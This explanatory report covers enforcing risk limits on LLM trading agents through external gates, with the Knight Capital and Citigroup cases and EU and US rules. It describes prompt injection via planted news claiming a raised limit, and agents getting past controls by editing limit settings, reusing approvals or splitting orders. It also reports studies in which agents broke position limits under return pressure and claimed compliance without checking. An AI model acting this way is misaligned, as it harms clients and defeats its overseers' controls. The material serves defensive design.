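# Enforcing Risk Approval and Other Trading Rules Outside a Financial AI Agent

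## What it means to enforce a rule outside a trading agent

A trading agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to read financial information, choose trades and place them through software tools. Firms that run one usually have rules for it, such as a ceiling on any single holding, a list of forbidden securities, or a requirement that someone independent approve any order or set of orders that changes what an account holds. The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the agent's instructions, but this works only while the agent follows them, and agents make mistakes and sometimes rely on false information they read. The firm can also put the rule in a gate, a separate component that can refuse, reduce or hold an order before it reaches the broker.

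### From market data to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The agent collects prices, filings and news, looks up its earlier trades, and reasons to a decision, often expressed as a target weight, the share of the account's value that one holding should make up. A broker cannot act on a weight, so the execution step has to turn it into an order with a side (buy or sell), a quantity, usually a limit price, and an expiry time. The order may then fail a risk check, fill only in part or expire, and the result goes back into the agent's memory for the next round.

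The language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments ("buy 2,400 shares of this company"), and the software around the model carries out the request. Many brokers accept such calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Wang and Saxena explain in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) that the protocol places each tool's description and whatever the tool returns directly in the model's context, the text that the model works from. The firm's rule, a price quote and a news article therefore all reach the model as text in the same context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a sentence that a stranger planted in the article. Attackers can easily use news to reach the model because, as *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out,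 the feeds are open and nobody authenticates them.

Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems for trading options, including every broker interface for agents that they could find. Of these, 17 can execute a trade with no mandatory human step, and none authenticates its text sources. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a pre-trade check outside the model, such as a size limit that the software applies before it sends the order. The sample leans towards retail brokers and open-source projects, so it is a poor guide to what banks and fund managers run in-house.

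### Why one person proposes and another approves

Financial firms were wary of letting one person make trading decisions alone long before AI trading agents existed. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes how an ordinary fund manager divides the work. Portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge the exposures, investment committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review the activity afterwards.

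The collapse of the British bank Barings in February 1995 is the standard example of what this arrangement prevents. Nick Leeson, who headed the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore, controlled both trading and the back office, where staff record and settle trades. He could therefore take unauthorised positions and then alter the records of them. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the losses at £827 million by 27 February, and at £927 million including the cost of closing the positions. The group's capital two months earlier was roughly £350 million. The official inquiry called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1995), but the bank did not act on their advice.

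Bank supervisors now describe the division of labour as three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of bank supervisors, the first line is the business line, which takes risk and owns it. The second consists of a risk management function, which measures and monitors that risk independently of the business, and a compliance function. The third is internal audit, which gives the board assurance that the other two work. The Institute of Internal Auditors restated its own version of the model in July 2026, in its *Statements of Position*. The lines are kept apart because, as the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) warns, giving one person or team conflicting duties can lead to the concealment of losses and errors unless the bank adds countermeasures such as dual control. Under dual control, two separate parties must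 act together.

A trading agent sits in the first line because it takes risk for the business. A rule that requires independent risk approval for every portfolio change goes beyond the second line's usual monitoring, because each trade must be approved before it happens. Approval is independent here if it comes from a person or component that did not propose the trade and is not controlled by whoever did. Software can qualify, but running as a separate program is not enough, because a trading desk that can edit the check can approve its own trades.

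Opinions differ on where an automated check belongs. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) puts it in the first line of defense, as a preventive control that management owns. The second line, which includes the risk department, monitors the evidence the check produces, and auditors replay its decisions. On this view, the check does not replace the risk department.

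### One order under three designs

Suppose an agent manages an account worth $1,000,000. The account holds 2,400 shares of one company at $50 each, which is $120,000, or 12% of the total. The agent wants to raise the holding to 24% by buying another 2,400 shares with cash already in the account. The firm's limit for any single company is 20%, so the agent may buy at most 1,600 shares, or $80,000 worth.

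The agent might ask for 24% because it confused the 20% limit on a company with a 30% limit on a whole industry. Or it might have read an article containing a planted sentence saying that the risk committee has raised the limit for this company to 30%.

**The limit as a prompt rule.** A prompt rule is a rule that the agent receives as text, here "no holding may exceed 20%". *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of trading agents, reports that such rules changed how much the agents invested, though not what they bought. But an agent that has mixed up the two limits or believes the planted sentence still sends the order for 2,400 shares, and the broker fills it. US rules require brokers to run their own pre-trade checks, but brokers have no reason to include this firm's 20% limit in them. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood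 and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when the agent's own compliance is the only enforcement, there is no backstop. Firmer wording may make the failure rarer, but it can't stop an order that a mistaken agent sends.

**A risk agent that only advises.** The firm now adds a risk agent, a separate AI agent that reviews proposed trades. It replies that 24% exceeds the limit. If the trading agent merely confused two numbers, this may well be enough, because the trading agent can correct the mistake and shrink the order. But the trading agent still holds the broker credential, the key that authorises orders, so it can send the order even if the risk agent objects. The planted sentence makes this more likely, since it gives the trading agent a reason to dismiss the objection as out of date. The risk agent may also have read the same article, or may be working from a summary that the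 misled agent wrote.

**A gate with the only credential.** In this design the trading agent has no broker credential at all. It can only submit a proposed order to the gate. The gate asks the broker for the value of the current holding $H$, of any buy orders still open $O$, and of the whole account $V$, and adds the proposed purchase $Q$:

$$w = \frac{H + O + Q}{V} = \frac{120{,}000 + 0 + 120{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 24\%$$

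Since 24% is above 20%, the gate refuses the order, cuts it to 1,600 shares, or holds it for a person to decide. It does the same whether the agent was confused or deceived, because its calculation uses neither the article nor the agent's reasoning.

The gate must not take $H$ from the agent's message, because an agent with the wrong figure could then exceed the limit. It must also include $O$. Otherwise the agent could submit two orders of 60,000 dollars at once, each of which would take the holding to only 18% by itself. The refusal has to be a hard block, which whoever placed the order cannot override. A soft block, a warning that the agent can dismiss, would return to the advisory design. When the gate cannot reach the broker for current figures, it should fail closed (refuse the order), since otherwise an order could exceed the limit during an outage.

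A less obvious choice is whether the gate should refuse an order or reduce it. If the gate trims the order to 1,600 shares, the agent still buys $80,000 of a stock that an attacker wanted it to buy. Reducing the order limits the damage to what the rule permits, but the manipulation still succeeds up to that limit.

### The reference monitor

Computer security calls this kind of component a reference monitor. The term dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson and his panel worried that a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. They proposed a mechanism that, as quoted in *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, "enforces the authorized access relationships between subjects and objects of a system".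 A subject is a user or program that requests access to an object. Here the trading agent is the subject and the brokerage account is the object.

A reference monitor must always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. NIST, the US standards agency, lists these three requirements in its current catalogue of security controls, and CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces them.

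The requirement that the gate always be invoked is also called complete mediation, meaning that every route to execution passes through the gate. This is hard to achieve because a spare broker key left over from testing is a route, and so is a browser session logged in to the broker's website. If the gate checks new orders but not changes to existing ones, the agent can get an order for 1,600 shares approved and then amend it to 2,400. Anderson's panel thought that security added to a finished system would never be adequate. For example, a firm that first gave its agent a broker key and later bought a gate must find and revoke every copy of that key.

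Tampering can involve changing the limit or the data as well as the code. An agent with write access to the settings file can change a 20% limit to 30% and then trade within the new limit. People can tamper with trading systems too. According to CFA Institute's post, the hedge fund Two Sigma settled charges with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for 90 million dollars in January 2025, after a researcher had modified live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The post recommends that no single team should be able to quietly widen a system's autonomy.

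A language model is too large to meet the size requirement for a gate. The weight calculation above takes a few lines of code, and an engineer can test it at 19.9%, at exactly 20%, with open orders and with a missing price, but nobody can test a language model's behaviour that thoroughly. A risk agent with a binding veto could meet the other two requirements and still let through an order that a formula would have stopped. Such an agent may still be worth having for questions that no formula covers, but the firm should expect it to be wrong some of the time.

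This is one reason to separate the component that decides from the component that enforces. The decider, which can be a formula, a risk officer or a risk agent, applies the rule to a proposed order and approves or rejects it. The enforcer holds the credential and sends only approved orders. In Gong and colleagues' design, a control plane makes the decision and issues a signed authorisation, which an execution adapter checks independently before it acts. The enforcer can stay simple even if the decision becomes complicated. The advisory risk agent is a decider without an enforcer. Enforcement can also fail if the enforcer doesn't check which order an approval covers. For example, a risk officer might approve 1,600 shares and the agent might attach that approval to an order for 2,400. A bound approval prevents this because it is valid only for one exact order, for a limited time and a single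 use.

### What a gate cannot do

A gate blocks only trades that break a rule, so an agent can still make unwise trades that the rules permit. The agents in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them. A 20% ceiling on single holdings would not have stopped those sales, because selling a holding lowers its weight. The firm could limit how much the agent may sell in a day, but that limit would also restrict sales in a crisis when selling was right.

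A gate also cannot correct a badly written rule. Suppose the firm had capped each purchase at 15% of the account but set no cap on the total holding. The order in the example is for 12% of the account, so it would pass, and the agent could repeat it the next day. CFA Institute's post describes this pattern, in which concentration builds up although no individual trade breaches a limit. The problem is worse with options, because the possible loss depends on how the contracts combine, and a limit on order size may barely reduce it. Wang and Saxena scored 22 systems that can place orders, and only 4 of them compute a maximum loss and enforce it before entering a trade.

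Akidau and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted in their security model, but they explicitly assume that the people who configure the platform are trustworthy and have specified its policies correctly. Gong and colleagues likewise leave people to judge whether the firm's appetite for risk is defensible and whether an approver understood what was being approved. They also keep a named person responsible for the agent's mandate and its consequences.

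## Knight Capital and Citigroup: pre-trade checks before AI agents

Two trading errors from before AI agents show how pre-trade checks fail. In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. Its checks ran before orders reached the program that malfunctioned, so they didn't catch that program's errors. In May 2022, Citigroup mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of shares after a trader in London typed a number into the wrong field and clicked past the warnings. Both firms already had a legal duty to check orders before sending them.

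### The US Market Access Rule

A customer who wants to trade quickly can send orders to an exchange through a broker's connection and under the broker's identification. If the broker does not check these orders first, a customer's mistake goes straight to the market. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, to require these checks. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access, and to trades that brokers make with their own money.

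The rule's text, which the Code of Federal Regulations prints as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), requires financial and regulatory controls. The financial controls must reject

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- orders whose price or size is outside set parameters, either singly or over a short period;
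- orders that look like duplicates.

The regulatory controls must block any order that fails a legal requirement that has to be met before the order is entered, and any order for a security that the person is barred from trading. They must also limit access to people and accounts that the broker has authorised, and immediately send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff.

The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but lets each broker choose its own thresholds, so a broker can have every required type of limit and still set one too high to be effective.

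The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot set, change or switch off the limits on its own orders. The broker may use an outside company's risk software if that company is independent. SEC staff discussed one exception in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). According to the National Law Review, a broker may assign specific regulatory controls by contract to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The exception does not cover the financial limits.

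This is a legal version of the requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof, but it only separates the broker from its customer. When a broker trades with its own money, the text does not specify which department must control the limits, and a trading desk with permission to edit them would still be part of the broker.

At least once a year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

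### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight did about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to SMARS, the firm's order router. SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

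The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote router code for it. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

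Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

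After the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old Power Peg code on those servers to run as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

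In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short (sold without owning them). This also affected other investors, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

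### Where Knight's checks were

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders internally, all of which came before the router. The 212 parent orders passed these checks because they were small and valid. The error arose in the router, and the SEC found no adequate control between the router and the market. Knight lacked complete mediation because it checked the parent orders but not the orders that the router generated from them.

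The SEC gives as an example of a missing control a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check needs very little information. If a parent order is for $P$ shares, of which $F$ have already traded and $O$ are in child orders still open, the router may send another child order of $q$ shares only if

$$F + O + q \le P$$

For a parent order of 1,000 shares, this check would have stopped the router at 1,000, whatever had gone wrong inside it. The check would need its own count of $F$ and $O$ because the router's counter had failed.

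Knight also limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the market price. This limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

The firm's position limits failed differently, because Knight had not connected them to anything that could stop orders. The unexplained trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions eventually added up to more than $6 billion. Senior staff could see them growing from the market open on a monitoring screen called PMON, which showed positions after trades had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when volumes were high. Like a rule in an AI agent's prompt, the $2 million limit worked only if someone noticed the breach and acted on it. Knight knew how to build an automatic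 stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when losses passed a limit.

Knight did not find any of this in its reviews. When the Market Access Rule took effect in 2011, the compliance department led an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise, and Knight corrected only the system involved. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He was supposed to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he had not noticed.

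The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation, or acting on the e-mails, could have averted the event. Either would have taken little effort but addressed only this fault. A limit between the router and the exchange would also have contained faults that nobody had thought of.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was under 3% of what the firm had lost in the market. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

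### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker-dealer had far more checks between its traders and the market than Knight had. Two UK regulators investigated how those checks performed, and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

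On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the order management system. The screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

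The trader checked the size, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down and the system substituted −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value. A system that failed closed would have stopped when the price was missing.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which applied to any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares and cancelled 58 of the orders. The rest were for soft blocks, such as those on single orders above $50 million or 30% of a stock's average daily volume. A soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million also triggered, but because of the missing data, its message at the bottom of the list was only that the value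 could not be found.

The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, a final confirmation of 291 orders that showed their total value, about $196 billion.

The orders went to Citigroup's trading algorithm, which divides each order into pieces and sells them over the day. More automatic controls applied there:

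| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused on arrival at the algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

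At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk report that showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. The trader tried several times to cancel the basket and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares excluding the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The bank lost $48 million. The damage would probably have been much greater if the trader had picked an algorithm that sold everything at once instead of one that spread its sales over the day.

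Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

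Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London, cut the hard limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

### Approvals that the proposer can click through

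Citigroup's soft blocks detected that hundreds of orders were too large, but left the decision to the trader who had made the mistake and had just checked the size and thought it was right. Because the same person gave both confirmations, they did not amount to independent approval. Better information might not have helped, since the trader accepted the second pop-up even though it showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

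Traders also get used to warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier error on the same desk, in November 2020, in which a trader closed a pop-up that turned out to be important. The trader said these pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

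Not every limit should be a hard block. A hard limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate trade, so it tends to be loose. If the trader had intended $58 million and entered fifty times as much, the resulting $2.9 billion basket would not have triggered the $4 billion block that Citigroup later installed. Tighter limits have to allow exceptions, so it matters who grants them.

Having a second person involved was not enough either. Citigroup had a desk that watched the algorithm's orders, but its staff were on leave and another desk was covering for them. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within seconds and did not escalate them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after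 the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

These monitors were separate from the trader, but the sale continued if nobody responded to their alerts. If the algorithm had held oversized orders until someone on the monitoring desk released them, the same inattention would have delayed the trade and cost little. When a trading agent's orders need independent approval, they should likewise be held until they receive it. Letting the agent supply its own confirmation is an even weaker check than showing a human trader a pop-up, because software can fill in any field it has access to.

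Firms also need to prevent traders from changing their own limits without approval. In another part of Citigroup, derivatives traders changed the maximum size on an automatic quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. Only 31 of these changes raised the notional limit, and the traders did not know that they needed approval. The bank had the rule in writing, but the system allowed the changes without approval.

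Software changes can also remove a check by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology staff to switch off some checks in its order router because an earlier system already performed them. Because of a bug, this also disabled the router's check for duplicate child orders. That May the router repeated child orders, as Knight's had nine years earlier, and sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. No later check blocked them, and the router generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it. The monitoring staff saw no alert because it would have come from the disabled check.

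### The European and British rules

The EU's equivalent for algorithmic trading is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6). The UK kept it after leaving the EU. It is more specific than the US rule about the kinds of limit a firm must have, but it also lets the firm set the numerical values.

Before an order enters the market, the firm must apply price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum order values and volumes. It must also limit how many messages it sends to an exchange, including new orders, changes and cancellations. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as it is sent, even if it has not yet traded. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This last limit, if properly set, would have suited Knight's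 problem well.

RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must therefore know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, so if Knight had used a kill function after ten minutes, it would have prevented most of the trading but still owned whatever it had bought by then.

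The rule on overriding a block comes closest to independent approval. A firm may submit an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it. This is much like a bound approval, although the rule does not require the approval to be single-use. The rule also covers only blocked orders. Neither RTS 6 nor the US rule requires independent approval of an ordinary trade within the limits.

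Several other duties correspond to weaknesses at Knight and Citigroup. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading systems before it is made. Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must run their orders through its own controls, and only the broker may set or change those limits, similar to the US requirement of "direct and exclusive control". Instead of the chief executive's certificate, RTS 6 requires an annual validation report. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it.

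Citigroup was subject to these standards in 2022, but they did not ensure that it had the right block at the right level. European supervisors have since tried to make the standards more precise. After the flash crash that hit Nordic markets on the day of Citigroup's error, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls and found them uneven. The review led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026.

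The briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by editing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Nor should someone else's consent let them override it without a thorough review of the limit first. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limits.

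For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as retyping the order details. That might have exposed Citigroup's mistake, although a trader who believed that 58 million was right could have typed it into the same field again. Where an algorithm splits orders, firms should apply limits to the parent and to each child, and check that the children together do not exceed the parent, a check that Knight's router lacked.

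ESMA's briefing also says that trading still counts as algorithmic when a person authorises each order, if a computer chose the price, quantity, timing or any other parameter of the order apart from where to send it. An investment firm whose trading agent proposes orders for a human to approve would therefore normally need the full set of RTS 6 controls as well as the human approval.

The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). In the UK, the FCA published a review in August 2025 of how firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports better governance but continuing weaknesses in policies, documentation and compliance oversight. The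 review introduced no new rules (Charles Russell Speechlys, *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). The FCA has since proposed moving some related technical standards into its own handbook and revoking another, with a final policy due in the first half of 2027. A&O Shearman's summary of that proposal does not list RTS 6 among these standards.

### Whom the rules protect

The SEC said the Market Access Rule was meant to protect brokers' finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. The rule requires customer credit thresholds, which keep a broker from being left with trades a customer cannot pay for. It also requires price collars and size limits, which keep one firm's mistake from moving prices for everyone else.

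None of these limits tests whether a trade is good for the client. A retired customer could put all of their savings into one volatile stock, and the order would pass if the account held enough money and the size was normal for that stock. Separate rules on investment advice cover suitability, mainly by governing what an adviser recommends rather than by blocking orders at the exchange.

The same gap affects a firm with its own investment rules, such as the 20% limit on a single holding in the earlier example. If the share is widely traded, the agent's $120,000 order is far too small to trigger a broker's size limit, and the account had the cash to pay for it. The broker's checks would let the order through whether a person or an AI agent sent it.

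## The Self-Driving Portfolio: an investment policy as text and as code

Large investors usually record their own limits in an investment policy statement, which sets out their objectives, how much risk they will accept, their time horizon and the assets they may hold. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) propose that the same document should govern AI agents.

The system uses 44 agents to decide what share of a fund to put into each broad class of assets. One agent judges the state of the economy, and others estimate returns for each asset class. Another 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, review two of the others' portfolios and vote. A chief risk officer (CRO) agent writes a risk report on every candidate. A chief investment officer (CIO) agent then combines the candidates into one portfolio and explains it in a memo to the board. In the reported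 run, the agents stop at a recommendation, which people can approve or reject.

### Hard constraints and soft targets

The example policy has two hard constraints and three soft targets. The authors ran the system once, in March 2026:

| Clause | Requirement | Status | Recommended portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset universe | 18 listed asset classes | Hard | Within the list |
| Tracking error | At most 6% | Hard | 2.41% |
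| Return | Inflation plus 3–4% a year | Soft | 6.87% expected, before inflation |
| Volatility | 8–12% a year | Soft | 7.54% expected |
| Drawdown | At most 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996–2026 |

Tracking error measures how far a portfolio's returns are likely to stray from those of a benchmark, which here is a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Drawdown is the fall from a peak in value to the next low.

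The agents may miss a soft target if doing so serves the policy's overriding objective, but they must flag the miss in the memo. In the March run, the CRO agent flagged the low volatility, and the CIO agent accepted it as sensible late in an economic cycle. Ang and colleagues think this is closer to how investment committees use a policy than a set of limits that nobody may cross. Flagging also improves on Citigroup's soft blocks, because the warning reaches someone other than the party that overrode it. But it depends on the committee reading the memo carefully. Ang and colleagues worry that the committee might approve recommendations without scrutiny, and they suggest requiring it to record a response to each flagged deviation.

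The split between hard and soft rules partly reflects what a check can control. A check can block the purchase of an asset outside the list, but it cannot prevent a market crash or guarantee a return. Software can, however, estimate volatility before a trade in much the same way as tracking error, so making volatility a soft target was a decision to leave the agents some discretion.

### What the code enforces

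As described in "The Self-Driving Portfolio", the two hard constraints are prompt rules, backed by calculated numbers and a human committee. Ang and colleagues write that the CRO agent enforces the constraints and that the CIO agent may not breach them. Elsewhere they say that the CIO agent "is instructed to comply" with the policy. Both are language-model agents. Ordinary code does all the arithmetic, including the statistics and the portfolio optimisation, so the agents don't have to calculate the tracking error themselves. But the paper describes no program outside the agents that compares the tracking error with the 6% limit and withholds a portfolio that fails.

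The scoring system also makes a breach of the policy possible. The CIO agent scores each candidate portfolio on six criteria, with a weight of 15% for compliance with the policy and 25% for past risk-adjusted returns. "The Self-Driving Portfolio" calls compliance non-negotiable, but in a weighted score good returns can make up for poor compliance. In a smaller example from the appendix, an agent's final return estimate must lie between the lowest and highest candidate estimates. The paper calls this a hard constraint, but in the sample file it is an instruction to the model, even though one line of code could test it.

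A gate could enforce both of the policy's hard constraints. For the asset universe it would look up each asset in a list. For tracking error it would calculate

$$TE = \sqrt{(w-b)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(w-b)}$$

where $w$ holds the portfolio's weights, $b$ the benchmark's weights, and $\Sigma$ the estimated variances and covariances of the asset classes. The gate knows $w$ and $b$, but in this design $\Sigma$ comes from another agent, which bases it partly on economic forecasts. If that agent's estimates are all 36% too low, the calculated tracking error is 20% too low. A portfolio with a true figure of 7% would then show 5.6% and pass. The gate would need its own $\Sigma$, perhaps from the risk department.

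An agent can also misread the policy statement. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a blog post about the paper, warns that every later agent may then build on the mistake, and that all of them may treat it as fact by the time they vote. The post adds that agents built on the same model tend to endorse one another's work. Ang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared errors and recommend using models from several developers alongside conventional optimisers.

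### How well agents follow written rules

A single run is not enough to tell how often the agents would break the policy, but other researchers have tested language models on written financial rules. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a set of trading rules and let them trade shares and cryptocurrencies for 30 days with simulated money at live prices. The rules ranked hard constraints above preferences, much as the Self-Driving Portfolio does. A program then checked the agents' decisions. Pass rates on the hard constraints ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

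The agents repeatedly had trouble with the limit on holding a single asset, especially Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.4. They often tried to apply the rule but made mistakes when adding the new order to the existing holding and allowing for price changes. A few lines of code would fix that, but stricter wording would not. The agents also had to explain which rules they had checked. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88% of the time, but many of its compliant decisions came with little evidence of checking, and some relied on wrong portfolio figures. A compliance statement written by an agent, like the one in the Self-Driving Portfolio's board memo, is therefore weak evidence that the agent checked anything.

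Agents can also break a limit because it conflicts with their goal. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on a position limit. When a user asked for a trade that exceeded the limit, all eight refused every time. When the models had a return target and nobody asked them to break the limit, two exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two more did so in over 30%. A firm that tested its agent only by asking it to break the limit would have missed these violations.

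In a longer test, the researchers raised the return target every ten rounds. No model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, and it was 84% in the last ten rounds. When the target stayed the same, the models never broke the limit. An investment policy with both a return target and risk limits can create the same conflict. Ang and colleagues rank the hard limits above the target, but this still relies on the agents to follow the ranking.

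Wording and social pressure also affect whether agents follow rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested a purchasing agent whose instructions included an environmental regulation. Most models complied every time when the instructions said that the law "requires" certified suppliers and nothing gave the agent a reason to do otherwise. Compliance fell substantially when the researchers added details of the penalty, and pressure from managers or colleagues caused large failures. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) includes a related test of how a one-sentence reminder about conduct affects trading agents.

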